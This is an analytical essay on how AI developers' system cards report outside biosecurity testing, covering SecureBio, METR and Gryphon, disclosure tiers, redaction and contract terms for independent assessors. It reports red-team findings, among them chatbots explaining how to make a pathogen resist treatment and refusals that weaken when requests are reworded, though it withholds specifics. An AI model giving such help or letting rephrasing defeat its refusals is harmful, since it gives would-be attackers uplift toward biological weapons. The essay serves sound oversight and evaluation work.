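The card has more numbers than SecureBio's summary, including a score to one decimal place for each of the four question sets. It also describes one risk more strongly. SecureBio describes "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, while OpenAI reports SecureBio's conclusion that the model could give "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with little computing experience. On the DNA-screening task, OpenAI mentions the record score of the version without safeguards but leaves out the reassuring result that the version intended for launch refused the task outright.

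OpenAI's summary omits SecureBio's observation that, without the outer filters, GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally put potentially hazardous information in its answers. More importantly, it omits a test of those safeguards that SecureBio ran after the limited release. The test, BioTIER, measures whether a model can tell dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90%.

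The 66% figure does not appear in OpenAI's account of SecureBio's work or in the card's section on safeguards. This may be partly because SecureBio could not run the test until after the limited release, and OpenAI had already written its account for a preview version of the card in June. The July version has the same text. But OpenAI kept editing the card. On 3 August it added a description of its own automated attacks on the model, and it could have added SecureBio's result at the same time.

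OpenAI did publish its own test of how the model responds to biology prompts, and it acknowledged "a slight safety regression" from GPT-5.5. On the most severe prompts, the share of responses that OpenAI judged safe fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. On harmless prompts, the share that the model answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%, almost the same as SecureBio's 99%.

OpenAI's 94.3% and SecureBio's 66% can both be right, because the two organisations used different prompts and OpenAI's measure can count a reply as safe if the model answers but withholds the dangerous part. Still, the card gives a much better impression of the model than SecureBio's summary does. SecureBio's figure is easier to put in context, because SecureBio runs the same test on other companies' models. Readers can see that 66% on BioTIER is well below the best, but they can't tell whether 94.3% on OpenAI's private test is excellent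 or mediocre by industry standards.

Both figures go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google added an outer filter. The change did not make the model refuse more of the harmless questions. OpenAI could have improved GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals in the same way soon after SecureBio's test, so anyone who quotes the 66% should say that it dates from shortly after the limited release.

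In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions that SecureBio assessed refusals but gives no refusal rate in that passage. This is the third card in which OpenAI reported SecureBio's findings on a model's capabilities more fully than those on its refusals. Three cards from one developer is a small sample, and OpenAI also publishes its own refusal tests. Still, SecureBio's own publications are a better place than OpenAI's cards to look for an outsider's view of OpenAI's biological safeguards.

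### Judging a card that has no counterpart

Often there is no outside report to compare with the card. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI also summarises biological testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, in two short paragraphs without scores. The centre's tests "did not indicate a broad increase" in capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that did not refuse requests. Readers can't tell from the card alone how many scenarios the centre tried or how large an increase it could have detected, though a government has stronger reasons than most assessors to keep such tests secret.

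STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is some help here. Researchers published it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It includes a three-page template for developers and worked examples of good reporting. Outsiders can use it to grade whether a system card gives enough detail to judge how rigorous the tests were.

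*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compares developers' recent model reports with the standard. It argues that publishing this kind of detail makes safety claims easier to trust and lets other researchers find faults in the methods and learn from them. It also points out that several developers already share many details with particular outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. Those developers have already collected the information and decided that at least one outsider may see it. The number of questions in a test is rarely too sensitive to publish, though some of the other information may be.

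The October comparison predates GPT-5.5, so it can't show how well developers report now, but STREAM's basic question also applies to newer cards. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes some of its own tests in detail. For one on laboratory troubleshooting, scientists wrote three questions about each of 52 protocols, 12 experts with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI based the pass mark of 36.4% on their results. For SecureBio's tests, OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions or the scores, or describe the experts the model beat. By July it was giving SecureBio's scores, but still not the number of questions or attempts behind them.

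The card gives readers less information for judging SecureBio's tests than for judging OpenAI's own. Readers might expect the opposite, since they can hold OpenAI responsible for its own tests but value SecureBio's because they came from outside the company.

Readers can also compare successive cards. OpenAI calls 22.1% the median score of human experts on SecureBio's virology questions in the GPT-5.5 card, and the mean in the GPT-5.6 card. The difference doesn't affect whether the model is dangerous, since every model tested scored far higher, but it suggests that nobody checked that sentence against SecureBio's paper in April.

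A card could satisfy the STREAM reporting standard and describe every question set perfectly, yet omit something important that experts noticed while talking to the model. STREAM was designed for evaluations with scores, but SecureBio learned largely from conversations that rewording requests weakened refusals.

### Saying what the review changed

When the developer's summary differs from the assessor's report, readers usually can't tell whether the developer's review caused the difference, but the assessor can. METR, which mainly tests for risks other than biology, has set a good example by explaining the review in its report.

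METR (2026) published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. In a note at the top, METR says it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR adds in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for confidential information, not for conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, or make any other changes it considered a problem.

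METR then notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still considers the work an excellent step forward and thinks it reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive details. METR was free to publish the parts of its evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public.

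Readers have to trust METR that the review was harmless, since they can't see the earlier drafts. But METR has made a specific statement that OpenAI or a former employee could contradict, which is better evidence than silence. The note also distinguishes OpenAI's legal rights from how it used them in this case. An informal understanding might not hold if METR found something very damaging, and METR doesn't claim that it would.

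None of this appears in the account of METR's work in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card. In other respects, that account is clearer than the ones about SecureBio. OpenAI labels it as its own summary, directs readers to METR's full report, and writes "we believe" before explaining one of METR's findings. The SecureBio passages have no such label, and in April a reader could have taken SecureBio's "we" for OpenAI's. OpenAI could label every outside summary the same way by adding one sentence to each.

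SecureBio published its general rules on review after the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment. It shows developers its reports in advance so that they can identify confidential business information, but does not let them remove unfavourable results. If it redacts anything, it promises to say whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, to stop its findings from "being taken out of context".

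The GPT-5.5 comparison shows why that last rule is valuable, since the public would otherwise have had only the card. But readers can't learn from general rules what happened in a particular case. SecureBio doesn't say in its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment whether OpenAI reviewed the text or asked for any cuts. It could add a note like METR's to every summary, giving the date of the review, the number of redactions, if any, and their effect on the conclusions.

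An assessor's note disclosing a developer's redactions is most useful when the redactions are large. If a developer redacted most of the evidence that the assessor found most informative, outsiders couldn't check much of the reasoning behind the assessor's conclusion. With the note, they would at least know that the published evidence was the weaker part of what the assessor saw.

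## Telling dangerous detail from commercial secrecy

A responsible assessor would withhold some biological findings even if it had not signed a confidentiality agreement. If a model produces instructions for making a pathogen resist treatment, those instructions will still work after the developer fixes the model, so the assessor would leave them out of anything it published.

The developer's lawyers may also want a dangerous passage cut for commercial reasons. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) includes an interview with a tester who withheld information for each reason, David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired by an AI company to test its chatbot before release. Relman said the chatbot explained how to alter a notorious pathogen to resist known treatments and how to release it in a large public transit system. He asked the newspaper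 to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics for fear of inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot because he had a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

Withholding the pathogen's name protects the public, while withholding the chatbot's name mainly protects the company. The company added some safeguards after the tests, but Relman considered them insufficient. Naming the chatbot would also tell an attacker which product to try, but Relman gave the agreement as his reason for leaving it out. Readers can tell that the reasons differ only because he explained each omission.

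Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, made a different choice with chatbots that anyone can use. He gave the newspaper some of his conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and named all three, but withheld others he thought were too dangerous to share.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

Developers have tried to agree on what to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out three audiences for biological test results. It is based on discussions among experts and the industry body's member companies.

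| Audience | What it may see | The Forum's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The research question, broad methods, participants' expertise, models tested, harmless sample tasks, main findings and limitations | Outsiders can judge the work and build on it at little risk |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Full accounts of how an attack might proceed, detailed methods and interpretation, and ways of improving the model's performance | Specialists need the detail, but it could also help attackers |
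| Those responsible for safeguards, and others who need the information for a decision | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private question sets | The risks outweigh the benefits even among trusted experts |

By default, the Forum would let information reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will not create an information hazard or an "attention hazard", which means alerting would-be attackers to a possibility they had overlooked. A headline finding is normally public, but one that confirms a specific new biological threat may move to a more restricted tier. Evaluators may share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

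These categories are sensible, but the Forum mixes safety and business reasons within them. It would keep a test's detailed methods from the public if they contain hazardous knowledge or if the test is proprietary. Its reasons for keeping training data private include misuse and "proprietary concerns". It doesn't ask evaluators to say which reason applied, so a reader who learns that something is in a restricted tier can't tell whether it is dangerous.

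The Forum is also inconsistent about whether to name models with weak safeguards. In one passage, it says evaluators should name a model that is already public, because outside security experts may then be able to help. Later, it says they should not publish which model has an exploitable weakness if doing so could significantly increase biological risk. A developer and its critics could therefore both cite the Forum when they disagree about naming a badly protected public model.

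Some experts consulted by the Forum want more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the model's answers should contain little that would help an attacker. The test questions might still be hazardous, but the developer has a weaker safety reason for withholding its evidence than one that reports alarming results.

The Frontier Model Forum called the tiers preliminary and said it would refine them. Its *Publications* page, which lists briefs up to July 2026, still shows only the version of 18 March 2025. In May 2026, the Forum published a separate brief on sharing information and reporting incidents.

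Another way to check whether a detail is too dangerous to publish is to see what competitors have disclosed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finds useful details in each that the other two lack. If one company has safely published how many experts took a test, a rival will struggle to argue that publishing its own number would be dangerous.

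### SecureBio's refusal list

SecureBio has a more definite rule. It identifies hazardous material by checking whether it falls within the refusal set of its BioTIER test, by consulting academics, civil society and governments, or both. Protected intellectual property is a separate reason for redaction.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how SecureBio built the set. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt had to win consensus approval over three rounds of review. The refusal set contains 398 requests:

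- 249 concern the highest risks, such as obtaining live dangerous pathogens or getting past DNA-synthesis screening. Models should refuse these to general users, and only specially vetted biosecurity researchers might have access.
- 149 concern research with both good and harmful uses, such as general methods of engineering viruses. Models should refuse these to the public but may answer verified scientists.

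Another 144 prompts are harmless, and models should always answer them. They include general or widely known information about risky subjects.

A list of hazards written in advance makes it harder for a developer to claim a new kind of hazard in order to withhold an embarrassing result. The harmless prompts also help, because if a chatbot may discuss a risky subject in general terms with anyone, an assessor should usually be able to do so in a report.

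However, SecureBio wrote BioTIER to judge chatbots, and the entries are questions rather than sentences from reports, so somebody has to decide whether a finding falls within the set. For example, the sentence "The model explained how to evade screening" is about a forbidden subject but gives no instructions. Marshall and colleagues themselves call the boundary of risk "a gradient, not a solid line".

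It's unclear who checks these decisions. SecureBio's staff maintain the list, apply it and decide the borderline cases. Developers and verified biosecurity researchers can ask SecureBio for the prompts, but they would also need the redacted passage to judge whether a cut was justified. SecureBio does not say in its published rule how many people it consults, whether they read the passage itself, or whether it must follow their advice. A government virologist who read the whole report would be a much stronger check than a friendly academic consulted by phone.

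Other organisations have started to use the list. The developers of a model called Beam tested it on BioTIER, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) carefully describes the result as refusal behaviour "under a specified policy for general users". Their use suggests that the policy is practical, but doesn't show that SecureBio has drawn the line in the right place.

Experts disagree about which details are dangerous. The New York Times showed the chatbot transcripts it had collected to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. One called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack. Google said its biologists had found Esvelt's Gemini conversations harmless and based on public information. Anthropic and OpenAI also said the conversations did not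 contain enough detail to let someone cause harm.

A developer has a reason to call a transcript harmless when it is defending its product, and hazardous when it wants to keep the transcript out of a report. Once it has called a transcript harmless, it has given up its safety argument for suppressing the transcript, although it may still have a commercial one.

### Canada's presumption of openness

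The Canadian AI Safety Institute's default is the opposite of the Forum's. Its guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to be as transparent as possible and to decide deliberately what to withhold. It suggests they consider withholding datasets containing dangerous information, lessons from attacking a model's safeguards, and test questions that could leak into training data.

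Commercial secrecy isn't on the Institute's list of three kinds of cut. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't ask companies to give up their trade secrets, but an evaluator who followed it could not present a cut made to protect a developer's business as one of those three.

Like the Forum, the Institute distinguishes between the public, trusted organisations, and developers, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it. It is more specific than the Forum about what the public should get in place of hazardous material. Evaluators should explain how they created and validated a dangerous dataset, describe its contents in general terms, and perhaps supply invented examples. For attacks on safeguards, they can send the methods securely to the developer or a government institute and publish a broad description of the set-up.

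The Institute also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and the uncertainty in their scores. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a likely range of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. That range would probably be of no use to an attacker. If a report omits it, the reason is more likely carelessness or a wish for a tidier result than public safety.

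### Restating a finding safely

A fairly simple test for a doubtful sentence is whether its author could remove the dangerous detail and keep the conclusion. In biology, the dangerous detail is usually the specific pathogen, step or prompt, while the conclusion is usually about how well the model did, how often, and whom it could help. The three findings below are invented.

Testers can report a serious finding without publishing the details that make it dangerous. For example, a fair public summary of a hypothetical test would be: "With its safeguards off, the model correctly supplied a step missing from published instructions for growing a dangerous virus in seven of ten attempts. We have withheld the virus's name, the step and the transcripts because they could help someone cause harm." "The model showed some relevant knowledge" would be just as safe to publish, but readers couldn't tell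 from it how serious the finding is.

Suppose the developer's safety filter misses 12% of the assessor's harmful requests. The assessor also learns that the developer licenses the filter from a small company and is negotiating to buy that company. The negotiations are an ordinary business secret, and readers don't need to know about them to judge the filter. The assessor could write: "The filter missed 12% of our harmful test requests. At the developer's request, we have omitted commercial information about its supplier. This does not affect our conclusion." The developer might reasonably ask for a short delay before publication to improve the filter. But if it wanted the 12% figure removed permanently on safety grounds, it would have to explain how an attacker could use the percentage alone.

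The assessor asked for the final model ten days before launch and received it two days before, too late to repeat its refusal test. This finding is embarrassing but contains no dangerous detail, so safety can't justify cutting it. A fair public version would state it in almost the same words. The developer might still call the timetable confidential, and its contract might support that. If so, the assessor should attribute the omission to the contract, provided the contract allows that disclosure.

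Readers can't apply this test to a sentence they haven't seen, but they can ask the assessor whether it applied the test. They should be suspicious of a report that omits its conclusions as well as its details, because a missing success rate is harder to justify than a missing virus name.

The test also has exceptions. Sometimes the conclusion itself is dangerous, because confirming that an overlooked method works would show an attacker where to look. A specialist may also be able to identify a pathogen by combining several details that are harmless on their own. In those cases the assessor may be able to say only that it has withheld a finding as dangerous, and which outside body has seen it. Such cases should be rare, since most test results are about how well a model performs and don't reveal a new way to cause harm.

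### Gryphon's tests of Claude in 2023

In 2023, before anyone had written such rules, Anthropic approached Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that later helped OpenAI with its GPT-4 trial, to test whether Anthropic's models could help someone make a biological weapon. The public learned about the work in pieces over several months.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), given to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July, Anthropic's chief executive said that current models could fill in some of the difficult steps in causing biological harm, though incompletely and unreliably. He warned that models might fill in all of these steps within two or three years if developers did not add safeguards. He said he was giving the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a private briefing to any interested senator. He said that government officials who had already been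 briefed found the results "disquieting". He credited "world-class biosecurity experts" without naming Gryphon.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) followed the next day. The company had spent more than 150 hours with experts, who used a version of the model without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools. The model gave accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge frequently in some areas, but only occasionally in most. Anthropic thought the advantage over using the internet alone was probably small but growing fairly fast. It also reported that training changes and filters had reduced the danger. It called the details "highly sensitive" and did not give the number of questions or the rate of correct answers.

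In November 2023, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* named Gryphon as the firm Anthropic had hired. Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's founder, told Semafor that the models were far more capable in science than he had expected. Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings.

Casagrande gave the fullest public account on 6 December in a statement to a Senate forum on AI, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), described there as a summary of "what can be shared publicly". Gryphon had written several dozen questions covering every stage of a biological attack and asked the models each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. Gryphon also worked with developers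 to put more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to versions that imitated older models. Those versions did significantly worse, which suggested that the mistakes would soon become less common.

One of Casagrande's examples passes the restatement test. A Gryphon scientist had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The scientist found that the models could solve common problems with that virus as well as a postdoctoral researcher could. Casagrande did not name the virus, and the conclusion is clear without the name.

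He also acknowledged that no sufficiently large experiment had yet measured how much the models would help an attacker. But he mostly wrote about "LLMs" in general, and Gryphon was working with several developers, so readers can't tell which results came from Claude. He didn't explain whether danger, a contract or both had determined what he could share.

By then Casagrande had already given officials a much more vivid account in private. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) says he took a small black box into the White House grounds in spring 2023. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024) quotes a later passage of Bloomberg's story, which says that Esvelt bought the synthetic DNA for one of the pathogens Claude had suggested, and that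 Anthropic had let Casagrande brief the government freely. That permission is valuable, but it doesn't show that Casagrande could have told a newspaper the same things.

Even the identity of the chatbot is uncertain. The New York Times reported in 2026 that Esvelt had asked ChatGPT to help him assemble the pathogen. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) retells the story without naming the chatbot. Esvelt may have used two chatbots, with Claude suggesting the pathogen and ChatGPT helping with the instructions. Knowing which chatbot he used wouldn't help anyone make a virus, so there is little safety reason for the public to remain unsure.

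Private briefings also escape public criticism, so secrecy can protect an exaggerated warning as well as hide an inconvenient result. Chemjobber, a chemist who blogs about the field, thought the test tubes proved very little, because buying synthetic DNA is a long way from making a virus. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, told Semafor that each stage needs trained people with hands-on skills that a model can't replicate. Officials may have heard these objections too, but the public has no way to know.

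Anthropic has published much more about biological risk since then, including the planning trial and the small laboratory trial it described in 2025. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* covers a 154-page report from 2026 on misuse. In that report, Anthropic described five cases of researchers using Claude for advanced biology that could have had harmful applications, and said it had banned the accounts. None of this later work appears to include Gryphon's questions from 2023 or Claude's scores on them. The questions may still be dangerous, but publishing the scores of a long-obsolete model seems unlikely to do harm now.

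## Standards and contract terms that would make an assessor independent

When Gryphon tested Claude in 2023, there was no standard it could have cited if Anthropic had wanted to control what Gryphon said. Several standards now exist, but a developer that hasn't agreed to them can mostly ignore them, so an assessor still has to get the useful parts into its contract.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

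The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, including SecureBio, that promotes independent testing of AI. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an outside evaluation independent and includes a checklist for assessors to complete.

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and promises to follow it in every assessment. Its own principles, published in 2026, use AEF-1's five headings and give a good idea of what the standard means for a biological test.

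| AEF-1 heading | What SecureBio commits to |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Ask for versions close to the released product and for one without safeguards, list the versions it received, and say if its access was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | Let no developer control its work through money or management, and disclose its funding and other conflicts |
| Analytic autonomy | Choose its own methods, and control the analysis and wording of its own reports |
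| Transparent methods and results | Publish its results, the tests and settings it used, the dates of its access, and how any shortage of access affected its judgement |
| Sensitive information | Withhold hazardous material and protected intellectual property, and say whether the cuts affect its conclusions |

SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests, and it may change or refuse an assessment if the protections against misuse of its tests are inadequate.

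AEF-1 is weakest on conflicts of interest. An assessor must be able to state that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Few developers would fail that test, because a developer can be an important customer of an assessor without controlling it. For ties short of control, AEF-1 relies on disclosure.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in what assessors must disclose. The checklist question on employment covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It omits jobs that ended even a month earlier, past consulting and pending job offers. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic for METR in autumn 2026 was discussing a job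 with Anthropic, but METR could truthfully answer "No" to the checklist question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling a developer's assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A milder version of the problem exists in biology, where SecureBio tests OpenAI's models and has taken donations from Anthropic employees. Readers of its OpenAI reports should know about those donations too.

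Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects more broadly that many of the Forum's members share funders and former colleagues with each other and with the AI industry. It is awkward for assessors to write the standard that certifies their own independence, but they also had the most experience of bad access and short deadlines. A standard that requires them to publish their conflicts of interest also lets critics examine those conflicts.

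### SecureBio's promise and OpenAI's approval right

SecureBio's most important principle is that developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". By contrast, OpenAI's published contract excerpts require an assessor to get written approval before publishing anything.

A developer with the right to approve a report can withhold approval until the assessor removes a passage, so it doesn't need to redact the passage itself. SecureBio could keep its promise by refusing to publish a weakened report, but the public would then have no report.

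The two may not conflict in practice. SecureBio may have negotiated a contract without the approval clause, or OpenAI may have told SecureBio informally, as it told METR, that it would use its review only to protect confidential information. The critical report on GPT-5.5 is consistent with either explanation, or with a strict contract that OpenAI chose not to enforce.

To settle the question, SecureBio and OpenAI would have to publish four things for at least one assessment:

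- the publication clause that applied to it
- the contract's definition of confidential information, which could be broad enough to include every score
- any side letter or informal understanding about how OpenAI would use its rights
- what happens if OpenAI objects to a passage or doesn't reply

SecureBio and OpenAI could publish the approval clause in their contract and keep the fee and technical details private. SecureBio's promise is sound if OpenAI had only a right to comment, but it depends on OpenAI's restraint if OpenAI could refuse approval for any reason. SecureBio may need OpenAI's permission to publish the clause, so readers should ask both organizations about it. A simpler solution would be one sentence in each report saying whether SecureBio needed the developer's approval to publish it.

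### The European Union's rule and its exemptions

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to an official requirement. Developers sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories must assess several severe risks, including biological weapons. Besides doing their own tests, they must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. This is firmer than the Frontier Model Forum (2025), which says its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate".

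The Code lets a signatory skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and accepted. The second is when it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

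The exemption for a failed search could matter a good deal in biology because there are so few assessors. If a developer offered four days of access and insisted on a veto over the report, every reputable assessor might refuse, and the developer could then say it had searched and found nobody. Regulators should therefore ask what terms the developer offered as well as whether it advertised.

The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A signatory could comply by giving an assessor much less access than the assessor would have asked for.

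The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is trying to define "qualified" and "independent". In June 2026 it invited experts to a workshop through a *Call for participants* (European Commission, 2026). Twenty organisations won places, and experts from nineteen of them attended the online meeting on 15 July. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports that the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on both qualities. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and in testing, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change.

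A score suits this field better than a pass or fail because the assessors have different strengths. SecureBio would presumably score well on biology but lose marks for taking fees from developers, while METR would score higher on financial independence and lower on virology. The AI Office should set a minimum for each quality. Otherwise, an assessor that is excellent at virology but easy for the developer to silence might still get a good total. If the AI Office scored SecureBio, it would also be assessing one of its own contractors.

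Some developers also define independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators may still be able to accept money from the company under this definition, but that depends largely on how large a fee has to be before it makes them dependent.

### Assurance levels and types of inspection body

Even a fully independent assessor may see too little to know whether a developer is telling the truth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system. At AAL-4, the highest level, they can rule out any significant deception by the company.

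Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to soon reach AAL-2, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and examining risks across the company. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

Current biological testing seems to reach AAL-1 at best. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had to trust a statement about which version was likely to launch, and it examined the model but not how OpenAI decided to release it. A question set that the developer runs itself, such as Gryphon's, provides less assurance. Nobody can assign a level to the work of OpenAI's two pandemic experts without knowing what information they had. To reach AAL-2, a biological assessor would probably need the developer's own test records, an account of how the developer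 made its release decision, and evidence that the released model matched the tested one.

These levels describe what an auditor can learn, and it may still be unable to publish it. An older standard from outside AI, ISO/IEC 17020, deals with a different part of the problem. It covers bodies that inspect things such as lifts, pressure vessels and factories, and its 2012 edition sorts them into three types:

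- **Type A** bodies are independent of the parties involved. They and their staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect.
- **Type B** bodies are a separate part of a larger organisation and inspect only for that organisation.
- **Type C** bodies belong to organisations that are involved with the items, and may inspect for others too. They must keep inspection separate from their other work, and the same person may not do both on one item.

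A developer's internal safety team would be closest to Type B. SecureBio looks like Type A for most models, but it would be closer to Type C for models whose training data it helped filter. It should at least test those models with staff who didn't work on the filtering. A consultancy that installs a developer's models for clients would struggle to qualify as Type A when testing the same models.

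Under ISO/IEC 17020, a Type A body may charge the company whose equipment it inspects, so the standard's types don't resolve the argument over fees. The standard forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences their results, but it lets the customer choose the inspector, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

### Contract terms on review and redaction

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out terms for assessors who work inside a developer's offices. It mainly discusses the risks of developers' own use of AI, but most of its terms would also suit a biological test. It recommends agreeing the terms in advance. An assessor has much less bargaining power once its staff have set aside the time and the launch is a week away.

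The first term to ask for is a deadline on the developer's review. A contract could give the developer ten working days to correct facts and request redactions, after which the assessor may publish even without a reply. A developer might object that its lawyers and security staff are busiest around a launch, and that it may need longer to fix a dangerous weakness. The contract can allow one extension, with a fixed end date, for a named weakness. SecureBio's public account of GPT-6.2 Astra appeared nineteen days after SecureBio delivered its final report, so a two-week limit wouldn't be a drastic change. If the developer missed the deadline, the assessor would still withhold hazardous material under its own rules.

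The contract should also list the only grounds for redaction. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. More than 100 people signed it in September 2026, including SecureBio's head of AI engineering, who signed in a personal capacity. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a similar list that adds legally privileged and "commercially sensitive" information but rules out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

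The contract should define "commercially sensitive", because in its ordinary sense the phrase covers a poor refusal rate, since customers might leave over it. The definition could be limited to information that competitors could use, and could explicitly exclude test results and the developer's conduct during the test.

Nobody can list every secret in advance, and an assessor may come across something the developer didn't expect. A contract can cover most such cases with broad categories and let a neutral person decide the rest. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority to settle disputes over what evidence an assessor may see, and a separate expert panel for disputes over its findings. A private contract could similarly name someone to settle disputes over redactions. In biology, that person would need the expertise and security clearance to read the disputed passage, and the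 parties should choose them before a dispute arises.

Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and did not require METR to get their approval before publishing. But METR removed some supporting context from the report without marking each omission, so readers can't tell where material is missing.

The assessor should be free to publish a note on each redaction, explaining the reason for it and how it affects the conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a useful precedent. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

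If a developer worries that the note will reveal the secret or make an innocent cut look suspicious, the assessor can keep it short: "The developer removed one passage on security grounds. It contained part of the evidence for our conclusion about refusals, which readers therefore cannot fully check." If the location of a cut would itself help an attacker, the assessor can describe several cuts of hazardous material together. Notes also protect honest developers, because readers who know that something is missing, but not why, will often assume the worst.

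### Contract terms on disagreement, government and access

The contract should let an assessor say publicly that it disagrees with the developer's account or has withdrawn from the work. Under such a term, SecureBio could have said that the GPT-5.5 card omitted its finding about rewording, even if OpenAI had refused to approve SecureBio's report.

A developer might fear that an assessor would threaten to resign publicly just before a launch to win an ordinary scientific argument. The contract can require a few days' notice, let the developer publish a reply, and keep confidential evidence out of both the assessor's statement and the reply. When a public company's financial auditor resigns, US securities rules similarly require the company to disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor and ask the auditor to state whether it agrees with that account.

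Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings but still requires disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. Such a clause might persuade a nervous developer to allow testing. But they warn that stating only that a review took place can create a false sense of security. An assessor that accepts such a clause should insist on the right to say that the developer used it.

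An assessor may be unable to tell the public about the worst biological findings, and telling only the developer may not be enough. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious concerns first to a senior safety employee, then to the board, and finally to a government body if the others fail to act. They would add the government stage later, because developers may refuse it while testing is voluntary. In biology it seems important enough to ask for from the start. Because US whistleblower law has gaps, the contract may be the clearest protection an American assessor can get.

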